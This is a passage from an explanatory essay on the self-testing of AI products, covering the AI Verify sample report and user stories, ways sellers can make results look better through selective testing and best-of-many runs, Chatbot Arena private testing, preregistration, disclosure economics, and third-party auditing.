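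These errors show that software can get a report wrong without anyone meaning to mislead. They also show one benefit of publishing test results in a standard form, which is that an outsider can find some mistakes without access to the model or the data. The annex gives ten fairness measures, including the eight that the user did not pick for the main page, so a reader can see whether a company put its most flattering results at the front.

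### A format that can deliver bad news

Despite its faults, the sample reports problems openly. The AI Verify Foundation could have invented a model that did well and a company that followed every practice, but the summary page shows 29 unmet checks and the robustness page has a warning in plain language. If the hospital received a report like this about its triage software, it would have good reason to consider other software, or at least to demand new tests, so an honest, complete AI Verify report would not be assurance theater.

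The format also helps companies that want to improve. Where a principle has unmet checks, the report lists them with their possible consequences and recommended actions. For security, for example, the consequences include privacy violations and fraud, and the recommendation is to reassess the risks periodically because threats change quickly. For fairness, the recommendations include looking for bias in the data and reviewing the model's settings. The advice is generic, but a small company without a risk department might find it useful.

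Standard questions help buyers too. A hospital choosing between two sellers of triage software could compare their answers to the same 85 checks and ask about the differences. The technical results would be harder to compare, because each seller supplies its own test cases. The sample report describes its test data only by a file name and, in the annex, the number of cases (2,500). The hospital would need to know where the patients in the data came from, and how closely they resembled its own, before it could learn much from any accuracy figure.

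Under a rule in the sample's introduction, a report counts as an AI Verify report only if the toolkit generated it in line with the framework and nobody has modified it. The page numbering ("Page 12 of 71") would reveal if a company had simply removed the robustness page, but the report doesn't explain how to check that the text and figures on the remaining pages are original. The rule also doesn't stop a company from keeping the whole report private.

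### Five user stories and no full report

Reading real reports would show how often they contain bad news, but the AI Verify Foundation's published materials include no complete report from a named company, and none is easy to find elsewhere. A company may have posted one on its own website, and others may be in customers' files, where the public wouldn't see them. The Foundation's *News* page covers new tools, pilots and an accreditation program for testing firms, but not the release of any company's report.

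The Foundation has published user stories instead. Its page *AI Verify users* links to seven items, five of them about companies that used AI Verify: Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines, the hiring software firm X0PA and the electric vehicle charging firm STRIDES Digital. The other two involve the testing firm Resaro. One covers its contributions to open-source tools, and the other covers an outside test of a search assistant at Singapore Airlines. Outside testers also ran the tests in a 2025 pilot described in the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, so the pilot's case studies are not examples of self-testing either.

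X0PA comes closest to describing a problem with its own product. Its model predicts which candidates an employer will shortlist, so bias in it could keep people from getting jobs. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, X0PA spent about two weeks learning how AI Verify worked, then used the fairness measures to identify areas where bias might occur and to help choose which inputs to use in training. This is a plausible account of self-testing improving a product. But it doesn't mention which groups X0PA compared, how large the gaps were or whether they shrank, so a job applicant who suspected the software of bias couldn't learn from it what X0PA had found.

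The AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success* is more open about the tool's limits than its title suggests. In it, Singapore Airlines describes trying AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about human resources. The toolkit could not test Joey's type of language model at the time, so the airline did the process checks where it could. It reports that it then built testing into more stages of development and improved its model card. These changes may well be worthwhile, but a reader who heard only that Singapore Airlines had used AI Verify on its chatbot might wrongly assume that the toolkit had measured how well the chatbot worked.

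IBM tried AI Verify on a credit-risk product, so its report might have resembled the sample. The AI Verify Foundation's *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* includes example charts but no written figures for the model's accuracy or fairness. IBM also criticizes the pilot toolkit. It suggests that all three kinds of technical test could benefit from international help because the science was still young.

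STRIDES Digital used the pilot version of AI Verify on a model that predicts how busy charging points will be. The AI Verify Foundation story doesn't give an accuracy figure, which would have been easy to understand because drivers can check such predictions when they arrive. STRIDES Digital instead explains how AI Verify fits its principle of "Do Right, Do Good, and Do Well".

The remaining company, Dell, also endorses the toolkit on the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* page, praising it as a framework for "honest, fair and equitable systems". X0PA and Singapore Airlines endorse it there too. Most of these companies have some stake in the scheme's reputation, since Dell and IBM have seats on the Foundation's committee and Singapore Airlines and X0PA helped develop AI Verify. They are not a random sample of users, though their praise may be sincere.

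The IBM, Singapore Airlines, STRIDES Digital and X0PA stories are testimonials, and none of them reports a test result, good or bad. The lack of good results is odd if the companies were simply showing off their best scores. Part of the explanation may be the AI Verify Foundation's questionnaire for companies, the *AI Verify User Story Form*. It has six mandatory questions, about the company, the model it tested, its reasons for using AI Verify, its experience, what it learned and its views on trustworthy AI. "Reputational reasons" is one of the suggested answers to the question about motives. The form also asks whether the company would recommend AI Verify, but it doesn't ask for any test results.

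## How far can a company shape its own result without lying?

The user stories leave out test results, but a company that publishes its results still has a great deal of control over them through its decisions about what to test and how. If it makes those decisions after seeing which ones help, it can produce a flattering report in which every figure is true. The table lists the main choices for the seller of the triage software, each with a reason the seller could give openly and one it would probably keep to itself.

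| Choice | A legitimate reason | A convenient reason |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | This version is about to go on sale | Engineers tuned this version for the test, and most customers will get a cheaper one |
| Test data | Records with gaps have no reliable right answer, so the seller left them out | The model got most of those patients wrong |
| Groups | Hospitals record sex reliably, so the seller compared men and women | The gap between old and young patients was larger |
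| Metric | Missed emergencies do the most harm | The model raised too many false alarms |
| Threshold | Nurses' own decisions vary by five points, so a five-point gap is acceptable | The model's gap was four points |
| "Not applicable" | The seller built the model itself, so a check on outside suppliers doesn't apply | The seller reads "supplier" narrowly enough to leave out the firm that labeled its data |
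| When to stop | The testing budget ran out | The score had just passed the target |
| Which run to report | The first run had a software fault | The first run had a low score, so somebody went looking for a fault |

A hospital reading the results would see the choice and perhaps the legitimate reason. It would also need to know whether the seller chose before or after seeing the results, and a finished report rarely shows that. Even the seller's staff may not be sure. People usually look harder for faults in a test after a disappointing score than after a good one, and they usually find some, because most tests have faults.

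The extra fairness measures in the annex of an AI Verify report limit the company's choice of metric, but the company still chooses the data, which can be enough to reverse a result. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two standard prediction methods on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting did better on average, but someone who reported only the five most favorable datasets could claim that logistic regression was better. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes a deliberately empty idea look good by reporting results on 20 of the datasets in a public collection. It notes that published papers often use part of the collection without explaining why, and that an outsider can't know whether the selection came before any results.

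In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model on health survey data to predict patients' use of medical care, then compared its treatment of Black and white patients on 12 measures. Eight pointed to bias against Black patients and four to bias against white patients. Some of the gaps may have been due to chance, but anyone could have supported either conclusion by quoting a true figure.

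Reporting one measure isn't a sign of bad faith, though. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, of bias against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people had received a medium or high risk score more often than white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both statements could be true. Because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending, no realistic program could have satisfied both standards. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of picking its measure dishonestly.

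A company can bias its result by choosing when to stop testing, even if it reports all the data it collected. Suppose it wants to show that its new model beats the old one, when the two are equally good. A single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference one time in 20. If the company checks five times as the data come in and stops as soon as it finds a difference, the chance of a false finding rises to about one in seven.

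### What luck can add

If each of k independent measures has a chance p of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one does is:

P(at least one looks good) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the triage model is biased, but each fairness measure has a 30% chance of missing the problem. A seller who tries five measures has an 83% chance of finding one that looks good, since 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83. Suppose also that half of all systems are sound and every sound one gets a good report. If sellers commit to one measure in advance, a good report should raise the buyer's confidence that a system is sound from 50% to 77%. If sellers can pick from five, that confidence should rise only to about 55%.

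Real fairness measures are correlated because the software calculates them from the same predictions about the same people. If one looks good by luck, others probably will too, so the true figure is normally below 83%. It would be 30% if the five measures always agreed, and 51% if they were equivalent to two independent measures. Measures that conflict, as in the COMPAS dispute, are an exception, because a good result on one can accompany a bad result on another.

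Picking the best score works in much the same way. Suppose the triage software is right for 90% of patients in the long run, and the seller tests it on 400 patients at a time. Chance alone will move the score by about 1.5 percentage points from one sample to the next (the standard deviation). If the seller runs the test on N separate samples and reports the best, then roughly:

Expected best score = true score + c × standard deviation

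Here c is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve, and it grows with N:

| Number of runs (N) | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 92.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 92.8% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 93.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 93.8% |

The first few runs add the most, so a seller can benefit without repeating the test many times. Larger tests leave less room for luck. With 10,000 patients in each run, the best of ten would average only about 90.5%.

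Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much picking the best result inflates a score, using 2,047 real datasets, all tables in which each case belongs to one of two classes. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Picking the best of ten random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that some training methods start from, added 0.045 on average. Picking the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040. Each kind of selection inflated the score in 92% of the datasets.

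In larger datasets, with 5,000 cases, the gain from picking seeds almost vanished, as it should if it was luck, but the gain from picking configurations was still 0.036, because some configurations really were better. The headline figure for the seed effect is uncertain, since a second experiment with one type of model found a gain of only 0.016 from ten seeds. Roth also found that changing the metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets. Reporting a margin of error may not help the reader either, because the usual 95% interval contained the score on separate data only 55% of the time.

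### Twenty-seven private versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined private testing on Chatbot Arena, where a developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model, see the scores and publish only one. The researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and identified the models' developers from the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

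The researchers also entered their own models. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A simulation suggested bigger gains, but the paper's figures conflict, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome.

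Private testing also gave developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that the top two providers each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 30% between them. Training on such data improved a model's result on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%.

Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. Its operators said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. They noted that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as the judge, so the 112% did not apply to the leaderboard. The margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. In the operators' own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a model's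 win rate against an equal from 50% to 52%. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, they added that picking a version that is truly better is acceptable, because benchmarks are partly meant to help select the best model.

The operators have the stronger argument about luck, since the gain is probably small and new votes after release reduce it over time. Their point about overlapping margins of error is weaker. If the difference between two scores is due to chance, a developer who publishes the higher one benefits from that chance, and in this case the benefit was four places in the ranking.

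The leaderboard operators' defense of choosing the better version depends on customers getting the version that won. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta had customized the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. They then arranged to test the publicly downloadable version as well.

Arena has since changed its rules, but its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw a version partway through. If Arena has tested a model anonymously, it marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. A developer who wants a score during an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the final model will be identical. The April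 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose standing instructions for a public model under test, but this is missing from the October version. Neither policy commits Arena to publishing how many model versions a developer tried.

A company that tests its own product has more freedom to shape the result than Meta had with Arena. Arena supplied the voters, held the records of the private tests and kept collecting votes after release. If the triage seller runs AI Verify's toolkit on its own computers, nobody else knows how many times it ran the tests, and no later data correct a lucky score.

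### An honest test of the wrong thing

A seller can also mislead a hospital without choosing tests or results that favor it. It might run one test and report everything, but use tidy cases from a medical textbook. The score could be accurate for those cases and nearly useless for judging how the product would perform in a crowded waiting room. Researchers call this a problem of validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

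Such problems are common even when nobody is selling anything. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. One example in the paper is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on the exam but fail with larger numbers.

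An advance plan would not fix the textbook test, because the seller would be committing to the wrong test. The seller has to start from what the hospital needs to know. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) likewise has evaluators define their objectives before they select tests and design the procedure.

A company can also cheat on explanation and fairness tests, but that is fraud and calls for different remedies from the ones below.

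### Plans, full records and reruns

The choices in the first table do less damage if the seller makes them before seeing any results and can prove it. Scientists do this by preregistration, which means filing a dated plan with a journal or another neutral party. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what result could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. A triage seller that could not name a result that would have changed its conclusion would have trouble showing that its test was more than theater.

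A company can get around a plan by running the tests first and writing the plan afterward. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers disclose their earlier trials, including how many prompts and models they tried. A company could still leave some out, but it would have to make a false statement, whereas without the template it could just keep quiet. In response to the objection that advance plans are pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, the paper argues that they are more necessary, because people can afford to keep rerunning the experiment until they get the result they want.

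A better safeguard is to commit to a test plan before the data exist. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their procedure on March 25, 2026 and applied it to six models released after that date, so they could not try out settings on those models first. The triage seller could do the same by registering its plan in May and testing on June's patients.

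Test plans have to change when something goes wrong. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a preregistered project that logged 147 amendments and kept all its negative results. Because the changes were logged, readers can check them for anything suspicious. Few benchmark developers seem to preregister their tests. According to a funding pitch on Manifund for a tool that makes test plans tamper-evident, a 2026 study looked for preregistration in 635 benchmarks and found it in none. The pitch's writer has an interest in showing this gap, though a count of zero is hard to exaggerate.

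Reporting every run lets readers allow for luck. A hospital that knew 92.3% was the best of ten scores could look at the average instead. Readers can also adjust for the number of comparisons, but the standard adjustment can help the seller. In their health data, Meding and Hagendorff found a gap of 12.1 percentage points between racial groups on one fairness measure, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for examining 134 attributes, the interval widened to include zero, so the gap was no longer statistically significant.

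That correction protects scientists from announcing effects that aren't there. A seller usually hopes to find no effect, so it benefits from a wide margin of error, which it can also get by testing very few people. The hospital should therefore ask whether the whole margin falls within a gap it could accept, which matters much more than whether the margin includes zero.

Outsiders can deal with luck more directly by rerunning the test on new cases, since a lucky score is unlikely to repeat. In 2026, NIST launched a US program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The program began with image analysis, so it would not yet help a hospital buying triage software. A rerun also keeps the groups, metric and threshold the company chose, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want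 outside auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria.

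## What does silence mean when publication is optional?

A seller that dislikes its test results can pick better ones or publish nothing, which AI Verify allows. Suppose the hospital has narrowed its choice to three triage products, and only two of the sellers have posted test reports. The hospital could treat the third product as roughly average, since it knows nothing against it, or assume that the seller is hiding something. In 1981, economists worked out when the second assumption would be right.

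### A box of apples

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as it likes but may not lie. If it says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If it says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

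The same reasoning works in a market with many sellers. Take ten products worth $1 to $10. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers will pay the average, $5.50, so the sellers of the best five products gain by publishing. The remaining five are worth $3 on average, so the $4 and $5 sellers publish too. That lowers the average to $2, and the process continues until only the $1 seller is silent and buyers can infer what its product is worth. Economists call this unraveling. Paul Milgrom published the result in the same year as Grossman.

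Grossman was most interested in a monopolist selling a new product to buyers it will never deal with again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Even this seller should disclose everything, since buyers will assume the worst that its statement allows. If a report compares men and women but leaves out race, such buyers would assume that the racial gap is terrible. If the argument holds, governments need to ban lying but don't need to require publication.

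### How an AI report differs from a box of apples

The argument holds only for claims that an outsider can check afterward with little or no effort or expense, such as the number of apples in a box or the weight of a diamond. Grossman excludes claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say exactly what would make them false. A self-run AI report fails this condition more plainly than it fails the argument's other conditions. Its figures may be precise, but the hospital can't check that a model ranked 94 patients in 100 correctly without the model and the test cases, which the seller holds.

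Large AI developers publish more than most companies, but outsiders still can't check the essentials. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model described in the safety document. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times. Six of the nine also had terms of service that could discourage outside tests by restricting benchmarking or banning some competitive uses.

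Sellers must also be unable to get away with lying. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes unraveling as depending on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Such laws exist, but enforcing them requires someone who can show that a figure is false, which brings back the problem of checking. Undetected lying is a more serious failure than the others. Expensive publishing keeps some sellers quiet, but buyers can still believe the rest. If nobody can catch a false report, a seller with a bad product can publish a good report, and buyers have less reason to believe any seller.

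Grossman offers a way around this for products whose quality is hard to verify but whose failures are easy to see. A carmaker, for example, can promise to pay if a car breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious of one that offers less than full cover. The triage seller could likewise promise to pay for every emergency its software misses. But Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product, whereas a missed emergency may also depend on what the nurse typed in and whether anyone looked at the screen. A seller with excellent software might therefore reasonably refuse to make that promise.

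The remaining conditions are also doubtful for AI. Grossman assumes that buyers are identical and agree about which product is better, but one hospital may worry most about missed emergencies and another about false alarms. The seller must know its product's quality, and buyers must know that it does, but many companies may never have run the tests. Publishing must also take no money or effort, including the effort of helping buyers understand the results. A patient might need medical school to understand the value of a doctor's research record, and a hospital board might have similar but milder difficulty understanding false discovery rate parity.

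### What a small cost and some trusting buyers do

Suppose the quality of products is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each buyer pays what they think a product is worth. Every seller has tested, nobody lies, and publishing costs c. Let t be the quality at which a seller gains equally from publishing and keeping quiet. Sellers below t keep quiet, so silent products have an average quality of t/2, and that is what buyers pay for them. A seller at t would get t − c by publishing. The two must be equal:

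t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 0.1, the worst 20% of sellers stay silent. Buyers can no longer tell exactly how bad each of these sellers' products is, but they correctly estimate the group's average quality.

Now suppose that a share L of buyers see no report and assume average quality, 1/2, while the rest still pay t/2. A silent seller gets the average of the two, weighted by how many buyers there are of each kind:

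t − c = L × 1/2 + (1 − L) × t/2

Doubling both sides and collecting the terms in t gives t(1 + L) = 2c + L, so:

t = (2c + L) / (1 + L)

When c is 0.1 and half of buyers are trusting, t is 0.7 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.47, so about 47% of sellers stay silent. The table gives the share for other values.

| Share of trusting buyers (L) | Publishing is free | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 60% |
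| A quarter | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Half | 33% | 47% | 73% |
| All | 50% | 60% | 80% |

In the 47% case, trusting buyers pay 0.5 for products without a published report, which are worth 0.23 on average. Their trust also makes it profitable for sellers of middling-quality products to stay silent when they would otherwise have published a report.

Once c reaches 0.5, no seller publishes, however skeptical the buyers are. Silent products are then of average quality, as the trusting buyers assume. AI Verify looks closer to this case than to Grossman's, since complete reports from named companies are hard to find. A hospital that marked down one seller for having no public AI Verify report would have to mark down nearly all of them.

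Sellers that never tested cause a different problem. Suppose publishing is free and every buyer is skeptical, but a quarter of sellers have not tested and can't prove that they haven't. Sellers that did test will hide among them if their quality is below 1/3. Half of all sellers are then silent: the untested quarter, with an average quality of 1/2, and another quarter hiding bad results, with an average of 1/6. Buyers pay 1/3 for a silent product, which is what a seller at the threshold would get by publishing. They can't tell which silent sellers never tested and which are hiding bad results.

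### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a two-player game to test whether real people are too trusting of silence. The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or say nothing, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. Revealing the number is free and the receiver can rely on it, so the game meets the conditions that AI reports don't meet. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it.

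The senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the numbers they didn't see. If senders hide the 1s and 2s, a hidden number is 1.5 on average, and a receiver who guesses 3 because it is the middle of the range rewards the sender for hiding it. The senders seem to have understood this. Their predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

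Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. The hospital's purchasing staff are probably warier than people playing a number game, but they get even less feedback, because a hospital buys triage software once in several years and never finds out how well the rejected products would have worked. The experiment shows that unraveling can stall even when lying is impossible and publishing is free, though it can't supply a value of L for the AI market.

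### What AI companies publish when they can choose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the models' effects on the economy. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

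The fall in scores overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own website, says the team made several indicators stricter that year. The mix of companies also changed. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed in 2024 the computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

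The five leading developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ended up together in the middle of the ranking. Under unraveling, the better companies would have published more and more to pull away from the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that the five want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, but companies that sell to businesses may also have fewer secrets worth keeping. IBM's disclosure also depended heavily on who was asking. It gave no written accuracy or fairness figures in its AI Verify user story, but disclosed more than any other company to researchers who asked for specific facts and published a ranking.

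Developers publish less about the safety of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no published data from third-party tests, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Only four came with a safety report on the agent itself. Leon Staufer, who led the research, says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by writing about the underlying language model.

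In the worked example, trusting buyers alone could not explain that much silence. With c at 0.1, 60% of sellers would stay silent even if every buyer were trusting, and here the figure is 83%. Publishing may cost these companies a lot more, they may have no results to publish, or their customers may not ask about safety when choosing an agent. Staufer found developers much more forthcoming about what their agents can do, which fits the last explanation, because customers do ask about that.

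Even a promise to publish doesn't guarantee a report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that its public commitments called for, as Fortune (2025) reported on April 9. In a less clear case, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more capable GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, with a safety report only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) and said the same had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro the previous December.

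They had found the earlier gap by accident, when they ran a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The test cost $6,000 and produced an unexpectedly high score, but they could find no safety report to compare it with. They later softened their criticism. Other people had raised the issue with older Pro models, and Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that produces several answers and picks the best, so OpenAI may consider one report enough for both. However, OpenAI had run separate biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, because extra computing can improve a model's results. Two people who follow AI safety closely took months to notice that a document was missing, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to think less of a product for lacking one.

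One recent ranking does look like unraveling, but it is weak evidence that silent companies have worse practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies and sent each a survey about its safety practices. The five that replied took the top five places. But replying is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave the graders evidence that they lacked for the other companies. The gap between the lowest company that replied, Z.ai, and the highest that didn't, Alibaba Cloud, was also only 0.01 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The ranking is stronger evidence that not replying lowers a company's grade.

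### Good reasons to keep quiet

Companies have respectable reasons for not publishing test results, and the worked example counts each of them in c, the cost of publishing. A report can reveal trade secrets, such as which inputs a model uses. It can show attackers where a system is weak, and a detailed account of failures on real patients could identify some of them. Companies also fear that the public will punish them for being candid. If half of the buyers in the example are trusting, a seller with a quality of 0.3 would keep 0.2 after the cost of publishing but would get 0.37 by saying nothing. Companies are in the same position with incident reports. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, found only limited progress on incident reporting in 2025–2026 outside the leading firms.

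Companies sometimes withhold more than these reasons justify. Trade secrecy may justify hiding a model's inputs, but seldom its error rate. A security flaw needs to stay secret mainly until the company fixes it, and a table of error rates for large groups of patients doesn't identify anyone. Fear of punishment is harder to dismiss, because a company that has to publish whatever it finds may choose to test less carefully. A hospital might be better off buying from a company that tests rigorously in private than from one that publishes the results of easy tests.

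The hospital could offer to read the full AI Verify report in confidence. That would remove most of the worry about secrets and attackers, so the hospital would learn more from a refusal than it did from the lack of a public report. Other buyers would learn nothing from this, and a small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get an answer.

A company can also publish a summary and give the details to someone with authority or expertise. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes this for models that developers use internally, with fuller reports going to regulators such as the EU's AI Office or to independent evaluators. The public benefits from such a report only if the recipient reads it and can act on it. Otherwise, a seller could advertise that it reports to the regulator even though nobody has read the report, which would be a new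 form of assurance theater.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares summaries with detailed public reports written by outside evaluators. Detailed reports take more work and reveal more, which may discourage companies from taking part. The paper still recommends publishing them at least quarterly, and it prioritizes agreeing in advance what evaluators will disclose and guaranteeing that the company can't block it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted such terms when they gave the evaluation group METR non-public information and let it publish its findings without their approval. A company that agrees before it knows the result can't later choose silence if the result is bad.

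### A register of tests begun

Self-testing could have a public register, as clinical trials do. A company would register each test before running it, naming the system and version, and could later publish the result or leave the entry marked "result withheld".

A register shows which results are missing, whereas a library of results contains only what somebody chose to contribute. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published test results for language models, acknowledges that the results missing from its collection probably differ systematically from those in it. With a register, the buyer in the example above could distinguish the quarter of sellers that never tested from the quarter that tested and hid the outcome.

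A company can keep its test plan secret by filing only a hash of it in the entry. A hash is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the plan from the code, but if the company later shows the plan to a customer, the customer can recalculate the code to check whether the text has changed.

AI Verify would find it hard to enforce registration, because a company could still rehearse in private and register only once it knew it would do well. The Foundation could refuse to recognize a report without an earlier entry, which would stop companies from registering a test after the fact but not from rehearsing. A seller that expected a bad result might register nothing and look like one that had never tested. The hospital can make this less attractive by asking every seller for a written list of all the tests it has run on the product, including those it abandoned. A seller with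 something to hide would then have to lie in a document that the hospital could later use against it, or leave the question blank, which the hospital would notice.

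## Does it matter who does the checking?

A hospital that relies on a list of tests supplied by the seller is still taking the seller's word, so a cautious one might want somebody else to check the work. But outside checks are not automatically better. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, private auditors measured factories' pollution and mostly reported the results the factories wanted. A field experiment there provides the best evidence on what makes outside checkers honest.

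### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. An auditor who honestly reported a violation could therefore lose a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, compared with 59% according to independent measurements.

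The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, about half of which moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Technical staff also returned to a random sample of plants to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

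Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a moderate fall. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which shows that they already knew how to measure pollution.

The particle figures show how little information the old reports gave. Among 100 plants at those rates, 59 would be over the limit and 41 would comply. If the seven plants that auditors reported were all over the limit, the other 52 violators got good reports, as did the 41 compliant plants. A good report should therefore have raised a reader's confidence that a plant complied only from 41% to 44% (41 ÷ 93). If the new system cut the 52 false passes by 80%, to about ten, a good report would have justified 80% confidence.

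The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have removed auditors' reason to lie without giving them a reason to go up the chimney and take the readings. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the readings were honest, whereas a voluntary AI scheme has no such regulator.

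Back-checks can be rare and still deter cheating. If an auditor gains G from a false report and a back-check exposes it with probability q, lying doesn't pay as long as:

penalty > G ÷ q

If a scheme back-checks a fifth of reports, the penalty for a false report has to be more than five times the gain from filing it. Such a penalty is easier to impose on an auditing firm than on a company that tests its own product. A firm that files ten false reports has an 89% chance that a back-check will hit at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10), and it could then lose all its business. A seller of triage software files one report and has an 80% chance of avoiding a back-check. To deter that seller, a scheme would need heavier penalties or back-checks on most reports.

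The clustering of readings just below the limit was a warning sign that a regulator could have spotted without visiting any plants. Nobody can look for the same pattern in AI Verify results, because the scheme sets no common limit and companies publish hardly any reports.

### A label for a gas-powered alarm clock

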